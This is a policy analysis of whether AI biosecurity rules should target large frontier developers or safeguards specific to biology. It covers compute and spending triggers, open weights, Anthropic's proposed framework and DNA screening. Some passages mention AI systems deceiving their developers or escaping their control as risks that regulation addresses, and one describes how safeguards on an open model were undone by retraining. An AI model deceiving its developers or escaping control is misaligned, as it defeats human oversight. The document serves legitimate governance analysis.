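# Governing biosecurity risk from AI: rules for large developers or safeguards specific to biology

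## The two options and the risks they address

Biosecurity is the effort to stop people from deliberately, or without authority, creating, acquiring or releasing harmful biological agents. It differs from biosafety, which deals with accidents in legitimate research. Artificial intelligence (AI) matters to biosecurity because software that helps a laboratory develop a vaccine may also help someone deliberately cause an outbreak. Lawmakers who want to reduce that risk have two main options. They can place duties on the few companies that build the most capable general AI models. Or they can require safeguards specific to biology, covering models with particular biological capabilities, sensitive data and the sale of made-to-order DNA, whatever the size of the organisation. The choice depends on which models add to the danger, at what point they add to it, and who builds them.

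### Two kinds of AI model

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task. The best known are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them mostly on text, and they produce text or computer code in reply to ordinary language. Anyone who can type can use one, for example to get a plainer explanation of a textbook page on enzymes. The leading models are expensive to train, so a small number of well-funded companies build them. These companies mostly offer access through a website or a programming interface and keep the model itself on their own computers.

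Biological AI models learn from data such as protein or DNA sequences and produce predictions or designs. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape of a protein from the order of its building blocks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how researchers used another model, ESM3, to design a working green fluorescent protein, a glowing molecule, that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one. The users of biological models are usually scientists. University groups build many of the leading tools alongside companies and tend to publish them for anyone to download.

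Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, drew this contrast when GPT-4 was new, and parts of it have since become less clear. Some biological models can now do such a wide range of biological tasks that they meet the definition of general-purpose AI in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The distinction between users is also weakening. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, thought that novices would probably fail with such tools because they lacked both biology and programming skills, but he expected that general-purpose systems might one day do that work for them. This has begun to happen. The benchmark study *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) concludes that leading language models can lower the barriers to protein design because they can look up the information, identify a suitable tool and run it.

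### From intention to harm

Someone who intends biological harm still has to get through several stages, and failure at any of them ends the attempt. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, call the sequence the "biorisk chain". In general terms, the two kinds of model could matter at these points:

| Stage | What it takes | General-purpose model | Biological AI model |
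|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Understanding the science and the steps involved | Explains and combines published information | Adds little |
| Design | Choosing a biological agent or altering one | Can operate design tools for the user | Predicts properties and proposes new designs |
| Materials | Equipment, regulated supplies, sometimes made-to-order DNA | Can help with planning | Novel designs may be harder for sellers to recognise |
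| Laboratory work | Making, growing and testing the agent | Gives instructions, helps when experiments fail, can direct some laboratory robots | May cut the number of designs to test |
| Release | Spreading the agent | Can help with planning | Adds little directly |

AI may also affect intention, which comes before all of these. Sandbrink suggests that a chatbot's concrete and confident answers could make biological weapons seem easier to obtain than they are, leading more people to try.

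Help at some stages raises the risk more than help at others. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of those who try learn what they need, but only one in a hundred manages the laboratory work. Perfect help with the learning could then at most double the number who complete every stage, while perfect help in the laboratory could multiply it by a hundred. A model that scores very well on written biology questions may therefore change the overall risk less than its score suggests, and less than a model that helps modestly with the hardest stage.

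Most specialists consider the physical stages of producing a biological agent the hardest. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that they take laboratory experience as well as information. Much of that experience is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that written protocols leave out. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. So far, AI has measurably helped mainly with digital work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models did much better at computer-based biology tasks. Laboratory results are more mixed. According to the Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, the physical barriers still matter but are weakening, and Chan and colleagues expect automated laboratories to weaken them further.

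### Wider access and worse harm

AI could make biological harm more likely by enabling more people to cause it, and it could increase the maximum harm anyone can cause. Sandbrink, who set out this distinction, links wider access mainly to language models. He says they spread existing knowledge, which increases the abilities of everyone from lone individuals to state programmes without raising the maximum harm much. Biological design tools, he says, do raise that maximum, chiefly for states and well-resourced groups with the skill to use them. He worries most about the combination, because a language model that can run a design tool could give many more people the ability to cause that greater harm.

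Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the upper limit should be taken seriously. Engineers already make materials far stronger than natural ones, and he sees no reason why nature should mark the limit in biology. If he is right, even a large state could gain from AI. The analogy shows that nature is no barrier in principle, but not how hard the engineering would be. Sandbrink himself calls an attack with an agent designed for maximum harm a low-probability scenario, because few people want such an agent and designing it would take repeated rounds of building and testing. According to Chan and colleagues, as of September 2026 no published study has taken a new human pathogen from AI design to experimental confirmation.

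The division is also not clear-cut. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology may gain more from a chatbot than complete novices do, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. A lone actor gets information but still has to do the physical work, while a group can pool skills and equipment. A state gains less relative to what it can already do, but even a small gain could matter more in absolute terms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it is still debated whether AI mainly helps novices or people who already have expertise. The answer matters to lawmakers because it could affect how well access controls work. Sandbrink thinks these controls can stop opportunistic users with modest skills, but expects sophisticated actors to get round them or to have legitimate access already.

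### Training compute, open weights and triggers

Every law on AI needs a trigger, a test that decides which developers, models or activities it covers. A common trigger is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Several laws define a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models, as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOPs.

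Compute tracks the abilities of language models fairly well, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. Halstead considers it an open question how useful compute is to a regulator for judging the risk of biological models. Biological tools do narrower tasks and train on narrower data, so they can become highly capable with far less compute. *Risky Business*, a blog from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, gives this as a reason not to rely on compute alone. The 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, accordingly set a much lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences than for other models. A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. The median projection in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is that 81 models will exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028.

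Open weights complicate any test for when rules should apply. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it privately and retrain it. This benefits science, competition and privacy, but Chan and colleagues point out that the developer can no longer monitor use, withdraw access or screen what the model produces. A duty to monitor users therefore has little effect after release, so a rule for open-weight models has to apply mostly before release to be effective.

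*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group prepared at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, sorts possible triggers into four families:

- features of the developer, such as its number of employees or its revenue;
- the cost of the model, including training compute;
- what the model can do, as measured by tests;
- its impact, for example how many people use it.

The working group advises lawmakers to match the trigger to the law's aim, exempting companies by size if the aim is to protect start-ups and testing models' capabilities if it is to prevent misuse. For biological risk, this advice supports a capability trigger. But a developer knows its revenue before it trains a model and learns what the model can do only afterwards, so a capability trigger comes too late to govern the choice of training data. A trigger based on the data avoids this problem, though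 it is a weaker guide to what the finished model can do.

### Three positions that are easy to confuse

A developer-based rule is a legal duty that depends on features of the company, such as its revenue or AI spending, often combined with the size of its models. One rationale, given in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is that a company is a more stable target for regulation than its models, which developers update almost weekly. The California working group is wary of general measures of company size, because a small firm can build an influential model (its example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek) and a huge firm in another industry may only be experimenting with AI.

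A field-specific safeguard depends on biological capability, data, use or material, and applies whatever the size of the developer. An all-model rule covers every AI model or every developer with no exemption for size. People sometimes assume that to drop the size test is to regulate everyone. Some hypothetical cases show why that does not follow:

| Case | Developer-based rule applies? | Field-specific safeguard applies? | All-model rule applies? |
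|---|---|---|---|
| A company with billions in revenue and a frontier model strong in biology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A university group whose model can design potentially hazardous proteins | No | Yes | Yes |
| A university group whose model predicts the colour of fluorescent proteins | No | No | Yes |
| A start-up with a translation app | No | No | Yes |
| A firm that sells made-to-order DNA and builds no AI | No | Yes | No |

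A safeguard tied to biology can exempt nearly all AI developers, including most developers of biological tools, since Halstead thinks most of those tools pose limited risks. It can also cover businesses that no AI law would, such as DNA sellers. In practice, it will be this narrow only if the dangerous capabilities can be defined well. Chan and colleagues find that developers and policymakers have yet to agree on clear boundaries, and a vague definition could cover much ordinary research.

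Peppin and colleagues come close to the field-specific position. They recommend focusing on biological tools, and on language models that developers have tuned for biological work, "rather than all general purpose models". Part of their reasoning is out of date. They concluded in 2024 that the models then available posed no immediate risk, but in 2025 several large developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. This weakens the case for leaving large general-purpose models alone, but not the case for examining specialised ones.

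What triggers a law is separate from what the law requires. A law that requires only the largest companies to test their models for biological danger is still a developer-based rule, even though the duty concerns biology. A legislature could also combine the two options by putting that duty on large companies and requiring every DNA seller to screen its orders.

### Three instruments, and the evidence that would decide

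Three legal instruments can work under either option. Testing with redacted reports requires a developer to check a model for dangerous capabilities and publish the results without details that could aid misuse or reveal trade secrets. Whistleblower protection forbids retaliation against people, usually employees, who report wrongdoing in an organisation. Liability requires whoever is legally responsible for a harm to pay for it.

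The case for a developer-based rule would be strong if help with the hardest stages came mainly from the largest general-purpose models, and if smaller or downloadable ones stayed well behind. Sandbrink wrote in 2023 that open alternatives were often only a few months behind the leading language models. If developers outside the rule catch up that quickly, a rule for large companies delays access to dangerous capabilities by only those months. The case for field-specific safeguards would be stronger if inexpensive biological models had dangerous capabilities and few protections. It would also be stronger if materials and laboratory work remained the bottleneck, because a check on DNA orders also works against people who had no help from AI. An all-model rule would need evidence that dangerous capabilities appear in models that no test of size, data or capability would pick out.

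Evidence on wider access is easier to gather than evidence on worse harm. Researchers can study access by giving novices a harmless stand-in task and comparing those who have a model with those who have only the internet. Halstead warns that finding out whether a design tool could produce something worse than nature has might require making it and studying it, which would be costly and very dangerous. A lack of experiments on worse harm is therefore weak evidence that the risk is small. Halstead proposes that governments begin by reviewing what scientists have already published about existing tools and keep the resulting assessments out of public view.

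## The case for regulating only large developers

The most detailed argument for a developer-based rule is in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. It proposes that laws on frontier AI should apply to the large companies that build it, regardless of a particular model's features or how it is used. Dean Ball is a policy analyst who calls himself a regulation sceptic. According to 80,000 Hours, he later spent five months in the White House as the main staff writer of the American AI Action Plan. Ketan Ramakrishnan is a legal scholar. Ball and Ramakrishnan are concerned about biological weapons, but also about large cyber attacks and AI systems that deceive their developers. They describe the paper as exploratory and do not say how strict the rules should be.

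### Why the company and not the model

The argument starts with the weakness of using training compute to decide which models to regulate. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but it almost certainly used too little training compute to fall under the bill. Such models improve with more computing time per answer. Training compute does not include that time, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing compute thresholds do not account for it.

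Compute is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include compute used to generate artificial training data or for failed training runs. States could answer differently, so one state's law might cover a model that another's exempts. Companies would also have a reason to stay just under the threshold. Regulators could struggle to detect this, because *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check.

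A fixed compute threshold also covers too much over time. If training compute at the frontier doubles about every six months, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates, a threshold set at the frontier today will be a tenth of the frontier level in about 20 months. Supporters of compute thresholds answer that the threshold can rise over time so that it affects only a small number of systems, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that raising it well requires a very competent regulator, and that even an up-to-date threshold would be a poor guide to what a model can do.

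This evidence weakens the case for relying on compute alone, but it gives less support to using spending instead. o1-mini was a small model from a company that spends heavily, so a spending test would cover it. Neither test would cover a small, capable model from a company that spends little. New methods can also spread quickly. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had published its own reasoning model by January 2025. Compute also has a practical advantage over spending, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, because the operators of computing facilities may be able to verify it from outside, while other measures of cost are difficult to compare between developers. *Beyond Training* reaches a more modest conclusion than Ball and Ramakrishnan do: compute remains useful as a first filter for finding models that need a closer look.

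Ball and Ramakrishnan's main objection to basing the trigger on dangerous capabilities is that if a law applied only once a developer had found one, developers would have a reason not to look. Such capabilities may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and experts disagree about which ones should cause alarm. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept in a note that a trigger for clearly dangerous capabilities might be reasonable if lawmakers drafted it cautiously. The incentive problem shrinks if the law requires tests for dangerous capabilities regardless of the results, but lawmakers still have to decide who must run them.

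Some dangers come from how a company operates. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign state steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might use a powerful model internally without releasing it. In one of the paper's examples, a company has a highly capable autonomous model that lacks certain dangerous, unpublished biological data and a much weaker model that has it. Each might look acceptable alone, but the two working together could pose a serious risk. A rule aimed at the company can require it to consider both. It can also require regular reports on everything the company trains, stores or deploys, which avoids arguments over whether an updated model counts as a new one. This is a good reason to regulate how companies behave, but it does not show that only large companies need regulating, since a small laboratory can also have weak security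 or hold sensitive data.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also reject rules on how AI is used, because these affect far more people. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments from businesses that used AI in decisions about jobs, loans, insurance and other services. On their reading, an employer that advertised a job on social media might have needed to write an assessment, because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement. Users are also poorly placed to detect a danger that arose in training. But these are weak arguments against safeguards specific to biology. A rule for DNA sellers, or for models that can design hazardous proteins, affects far fewer organisations than a rule for everyone who uses AI in hiring.

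The remaining premise is that governments have little technical expertise and should not spread it thinly. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier. A small team of officials could get to know that many companies well, but not thousands of developers. Of the four premises, this one most directly supports a size test.

### A sample trigger, and the comparison with banks

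The paper offers sample statutory wording that defines a "covered frontier developer" as any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Covered research means work on models that learn from extensive and diverse data, with the express or foreseeable aim that they perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at a level comparable to human thinking or above it. The paper presents this wording only as an illustration. Lawmakers could choose another sum, count only spending on computing, or combine the spending test with a model test such as 10^26 operations.

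This wording counts only spending on AI, so it would exclude a huge firm in another industry that is merely experimenting with AI. The California working group had worried that company-based thresholds could cover such firms. A drawback for biosecurity is that the wording would probably also exclude a company that spent $1 billion a year purely on protein-design models, since those models are not meant to perform tasks across many domains.

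The paper's main precedent is finance. American law regulates many banks and insurers as institutions, with duties that vary with features such as size, whereas it regulates medicines product by product. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute the difference to the fact that a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, while a drug that has left the factory does not usually become riskier because of what the manufacturer does later. Drug development is also slow and changes little from year to year, while AI changes quickly. They think frontier AI resembles banking because hundreds of millions of people may depend on a system that its developer keeps running, changing and defending against attack.

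The comparison works well for a chatbot that a company hosts on its own computers, but less well for open-weight models, which include many biological models. An open-weight model is more like a drug that has already shipped, except that users can alter the model. By the paper's reasoning, rules for individual products may suit open-weight models better than rules for companies.

The Decoder reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers a different precedent, the US Federal Aviation Administration, and wants AI models, like aircraft, to pass technical inspections before release. That is closer to how the law treats medicines. A law that covers only large developers could still require such inspections.

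### Cost, innovation and early warning

Part of the cost of complying with a law is fixed. A company needs legal advice, written procedures and perhaps an outside evaluator whether it has fifty employees or fifty thousand. In an invented example, a minimum cost of $2 million a year would equal 0.2% of a $1 billion research budget but 20% of a $10 million one. Some small laboratories would give up the work or sell themselves to a larger firm, and the market would become more concentrated. Caputo (2025) makes the related point that rules for the companies that scale up training put the burden on those best able to bear it and keep it away from users. However, Ball and Ramakrishnan give no cost figures, so their argument supports some exemption for small developers without showing where it should end. The right threshold would depend on the duty, because keeping a record of who downloads a model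 costs much less than commissioning an independent evaluation.

Small developers in biology include academic groups working on vaccines and medicines. The Belfer Center warns that overreaching rules could slow American biomedical research as well as AI. It treats this slowdown as a national-security risk to weigh against the risk that weak rules permit a catastrophe.

Other critics think that even rules limited to large firms would burden the industry too much. David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump administration on AI, called a proposed AI agency "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval and that the US technology industry would be hobbled. Fortune (2026) replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Sacks's objection applies mainly to laws that require approval before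 release. Limiting such a law to a few companies would shorten any queue, but the models with the most users would still have to wait.

With few companies to oversee, officials can also learn about new capabilities early. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this may be the main purpose of regulation for now, because the risks are so uncertain. At present, governments and the public depend largely on what companies choose to do. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that in biological testing, some developers give outside evaluators less access than others do, companies often set the scope of the tests themselves, and no rule requires them to act on the results. Legal requirements could fix each of these problems.

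Large developers also matter when someone else built the biological tool. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that agents based on the most advanced AI systems may increasingly coordinate several biological tools, from scientific reasoning and planning to laboratory automation. The Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, is acknowledging a risk that its members' own products may create, though it calls its assessment preliminary. If the assessment is right, testing a large company's agent would give some warning of what non-experts could do with a university's protein-design model, but not of what experts could do with that model without an agent's help.

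### Evasion through subsidiaries

A company might try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its research among several legal entities, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that existing law already has ways to deal with this tactic. Courts can "pierce the veil" and hold owners responsible for a company they control. Labour law can treat closely connected firms as a single employer, and banking law has tests for who controls an institution. They add that evasion would be unusually easy to spot in AI, because so few companies can plausibly claim to be at the frontier.

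This reply is convincing for well-known developers, which would struggle to hide a billion dollars of research behind shell companies. Disputes over what counts as research spending would be harder to settle. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that if developers may count only the final training run and leave out repeated work and abandoned attempts, they can keep much of their development out of oversight. A spending trigger therefore needs its own accounting rules, though it at least starts from accounts that companies already keep.

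None of these legal doctrines helps with a truly independent small company. *Beyond Training* cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways to reach frontier capabilities below a compute threshold, such as adapting a smaller existing model or reusing parts of other models. A firm that starts from someone else's work may also spend very little. A developer-based rule was never meant to cover such a firm, so the firm is not evading it.

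### When dangerous capability spreads

For biosecurity, the most serious objection to the proposal is that dangerous capabilities could spread so widely that models well behind the frontier could help many people create or use highly destructive biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this objection themselves, and say that in that case their proposal "may not be an adequate approach". They still think it would be necessary, because the most advanced systems would pose further risks and someone would need to study them.

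They write that "we do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate everything behind the frontier. They consider a separate rule for companies that make a particular kind of risky system, such as one that poses biological-weapons risks. This could work if there were few such companies, but they doubt the number would stay small if capabilities were spreading fast. Strict limits on owning and using powerful models might follow, but these would seriously reduce personal liberty and might not work unless other countries joined in. They most confidently support heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier AI.

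The concession matters more for biology than for some of the other risks in the paper. A rule for the companies with the most advanced systems covers most of the risk that such a system might deceive its developer. But a biological weapon is just as dangerous if the model that helped design it was two years behind the frontier, so for biology such a rule can only delay the risk.

Biological AI models present a further difficulty because they may be dangerous without ever having been at the frontier of general-purpose AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they do not consider narrow systems that perform specific tasks. Their examples are software for insurance claims, image classification and facial recognition, but most protein and DNA models fit the same description. They chose this limit on their scope, and it does not imply that they consider biological models safe. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026),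 which proposes outside audits of the leading companies, does allow that thresholds may need to take account of particularly dangerous narrow systems.

The paper also overlooks controls on the materials that a biological attack would require. When it discusses a world of widespread capability, it moves from rules for companies to restrictions on people who possess models. Controls on materials could work regardless of who made the model, and would interfere much less with ordinary users.

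### Anthropic's proposal

In June 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and would have to obey such a law, proposed a framework that would cover developers that meet two criteria (Anthropic, 2026). A developer must develop models that take more than 10^25 operations to train, and it must either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's summary of the plan, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says the rules "should apply only" to models and developers of this size. In *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*, The Indian Express expects the criteria to cover a handful of other companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta.

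Some hypothetical cases show how this differs from Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger:

| Case | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger | Anthropic's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| A company spends $2 billion a year on general-purpose AI and has trained a model with 10^26 operations | Applies | Apply |
| A company earns $600 million from AI, spends $700 million on general-purpose research and has trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations | Does not apply | Apply |
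| A company spends $1.2 billion on general-purpose AI, but its largest model took 5 × 10^24 operations | Applies | Do not apply |
| A start-up spends $200 million, earns $50 million from AI and has trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations | Does not apply | Do not apply |
| A university group releases a small model that can design potentially hazardous proteins | Does not apply | Do not apply |

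A rich company with efficient training methods could stay below Anthropic's compute criterion, which is the weakness Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to avoid. The framework partly addresses this by requiring developers it already covers to discuss every model they offer to outside users, including small ones, in their regular risk reports.

Anthropic also expects the criteria to become outdated, because the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall. It says a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense, and it would have a government agency review the criteria at least once a year. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, goes further, arguing that Congress should direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on the relevant capabilities and keep it up to date. Either change could bring smaller developers under the law, but both raise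 Ball and Ramakrishnan's concern that developers will avoid looking for capabilities that trigger regulation.

To address the risks that a developer-based rule leaves out, Anthropic proposes a second set of measures meant to work "wherever the capability originates". They include synthesis screening, background checks for people who work with the most dangerous pathogens, and enforceable safety standards for privately funded laboratories. The framework therefore combines the two options, using company size to decide who must test AI models and field-specific safeguards for materials and laboratories. But none of these measures puts a specific duty on a small developer of biological AI models.

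### What large companies gain and lose

Anthropic's plan would impose costs on the companies it covers but not on their smaller rivals. Covered companies would have to test for biological and other catastrophic risks, publish a risk report every six months, pay for outside evaluation and maintain a security programme. Fines would rise with repeated violations and with worldwide revenue. Stronger versions of the plan would let the government stop a company from releasing further models.

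Critics nevertheless suspect large firms want such rules for their own benefit. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America*, an opinion article, accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which means bending regulation to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The article warns that government may reserve the best models for a few favoured corporations. Exempting small developers weakens the simplest form of the capture charge, because a rule that burdens only the largest firms is a poor way to keep newcomers out. Such a rule could still discourage a growing company from expanding past the exemption's limit.

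Large firms may gain more from helping to write the details. One possible gain is pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, leaving companies with a single and possibly weaker set of rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's plan specified pre-emption far more fully than the measurement methods, the thresholds and the institutions that would assess the models. Anthropic's framework, published eight days later in June, was more demanding, opposing pre-emption unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as the framework.

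In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which then drew criticism from people who want strict rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the bill would override the main state laws on frontier AI while letting outside evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects that evaluators would then compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for them, although the June framework had suggested that governments publish standards and explore licensing. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that grave harm was foreseeable and imminent. The harm would have to cause more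 than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model escaping its developer's control. These objections concern what the law would make large companies do, and they would apply equally if the law used a different test to decide which companies it covers.

Sacks made the opposite criticism of the same bill. He argued in a post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), that a threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". That would be a fair criticism of a compute threshold alone, but the June framework's revenue and spending criteria would protect most start-ups, at least until $500 million of AI revenue became ordinary.

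Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the draft put the June framework into legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted. He said its wording on pre-emption was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that a circulated bill rarely contains everything its sponsor wants, but thought it a bad sign that a company known for its concern with safety had offered this one to lawmakers as a starting point.

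## The case for safeguards tied to biology

Neither Anthropic's criteria nor Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger would cover a university group whose model can design hazardous proteins. Supporters of field-specific safeguards point to this gap and argue that in biology, a developer's budget and a model's size are poor guides to risk, because a small model trained on the right data can be more dangerous than a large one.

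### Cheap models and uneven danger

Some widely used biological models cost very little to train. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Langenkamp and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of RoseTTAFold, which predicts protein structures. Its training took four weeks on eight graphics processors, which would have cost about $10,000 at 2023 cloud prices. GPT-4, the leading language model at the time, reportedly cost about $63 million. A developer could train a model like RoseTTAFold about 100,000 times before reaching the $1 billion spending threshold in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger.

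*Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), a white paper from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, gives a reason to doubt that training compute reliably indicates which biological models are dangerous. AlphaFold 3, which predicts structures, took 1.38 × 10^23 operations to train. RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins, took 2.14 × 10^20, about 650 times fewer. Rivera thinks the ability to design new proteins could create more hazards than the ability to predict structures. But the 2023 executive order's threshold for biological models was 10^23 operations, so it would have covered AlphaFold 3 and missed RFdiffusion. Size does not reliably predict performance either. On ProteinGym, a public set of tests that includes predicting the effects of mutations, a small model called GEMME ranked tenth of 72, ahead of some larger protein language models.

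These are only a few examples, and AlphaFold 3 and RFdiffusion do different jobs. More compute may still bring more ability among models of the same kind. Halstead, writing in his own name on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues more generally that biological tools vary more than language models do, so the link between compute and risk is likely to be weaker. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), a submission to the US AI Safety Institute, adds that the biological models with the most potential for harm may be small ones with particularly worrying capabilities.

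### A narrow class of models

Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, in *AI and biosecurity*, a policy article that *Science* published in August 2024, propose mandatory rules for biological models. At first, the rules would cover only models that meet one of two criteria:

- the developer trained the model with very large computational resources (for example, more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations) on very large quantities of biological sequence data, structure data or both; or
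- the developer trained it with at least a lower quantity of computational resources on especially sensitive biological data that are not widely accessible (for example, new data linking the genes of viruses to traits with the capacity for pandemic spread).

A federal agency could require an independent evaluation of these models before release and impose safety measures if needed, with a presumption in favour of openness. The rules would apply to both companies and universities, regardless of who funded the research. Regulators could adjust the definition within limits, for instance to include models that run laboratory experiments on their own but were not trained on biological data. Other models would be exempt, because Bloomfield and colleagues think that trying to control "a vast swath of AI research" would probably do more harm than good.

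They also argue that voluntary commitments are not enough, because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, model developers often lack expertise in biosecurity, and the field has no standard way to assess the risks. They note that society does not rely on scientists' promises alone to protect the human subjects of experiments, and see no reason to do so here.

The compute figure in the first criterion is surprisingly high. It comes from the executive order's threshold for general models, and Halstead notes that no biological tool at the time exceeded even 10^25 operations. So the first criterion would have covered no existing biological tool, and only the data criterion would have had any effect.

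The research centre behind the article has since moved away from compute as a criterion. In December 2024 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security recommended scrutiny of models trained with more than 10^23 operations, but also of any model trained on highly sensitive data and any model whose developer claimed a capability of concern. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the *Science* article, drops compute altogether. It proposes a review of risks and benefits before training begins, whenever the developer can reasonably expect a capability of concern or plans to use sensitive pathogen data. Researchers who once proposed compute as a criterion now do without it, which counts against using it. But these proposals come from one centre, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups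 would be.

### Which capabilities should cause concern

A trigger based on capability needs a list of the capabilities that matter. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), base one on existing US policy on dual-use research (research that could bring both benefit and serious harm). For each experimental result that already calls for a risk assessment, they describe how an AI model might help produce it. The list broadly covers help with making a biological agent spread more easily, cause worse disease or overcome immunity and treatment. The paper reported that researchers had fully achieved and validated only one of its examples at the time.

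Pannu and colleagues would test first for capabilities that could lead to a pandemic. A toxin harms the people exposed to it, while a contagious disease can keep spreading and overwhelm hospitals. Ordinary biosafety practice focuses more on smaller and more common accidents. Putting pandemic risks first also keeps the regulated class small, in line with their advice to use "a scalpel rather than an ax".

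Pannu and colleagues advise against building the tests around a list of named pathogens. Such a list makes a rule easy to follow and is still useful for controlling access to physical organisms. But biotechnology increasingly combines parts of different organisms, so a model could contribute to something that appears on no list. Focusing on capabilities avoids this problem but makes the rule less clear. A developer can check a list in minutes, whereas someone has to turn a capability into a test and decide what result is too dangerous. They accept that their categories are still generic, and they want governments and developers to agree on standard tests, with thresholds fixed in advance and a specific safety measure attached to each.

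### Four difficulties for regulators

Moulange and colleagues give four reasons why rules written for large language models may work badly for biological tools. Two of them are that regulators cannot easily separate harmful tools from permissible ones, and that controls on computing power have little effect on models that need little of it.

The other two concern the developers. In 2023 the White House could begin with voluntary commitments from seven leading AI companies, but biological tools come from academic laboratories and start-ups around the world. Regulators would have more developers to consult and monitor, and countries would have to align their laws to stop developers from moving to wherever the rules are most lenient. Many of these developers also publish their models openly, so users can remove any safeguards.

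Once a model's weights are public, others can undo its safeguards. The developers of Evo, a model trained on genomes, left certain viral data out of its training to guard against misuse, then published the weights. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, other scientists had retrained the model on data about human viruses within weeks. Those viruses were harmless, but retraining an open model often costs much less than building a new one. Before a model is released, evaluators therefore have to consider what others could cheaply turn it into.

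The difficulties with compute and with telling tools apart weaken the case for applying language-model rules to biology. The number of developers and their habit of publishing openly are problems for field-specific safeguards too. A developer-based rule avoids both problems because it does not cover most of these developers.

### Four possible triggers

A legislature that wanted to cover biological models could choose among four main triggers, or combine them:

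| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Who must measure it | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every model | All models, harmless or dangerous | Models from outside the country; dangerous models that overstretched officials overlook | Nobody measures anything, but officials must find every developer | Move abroad or publish anonymously |
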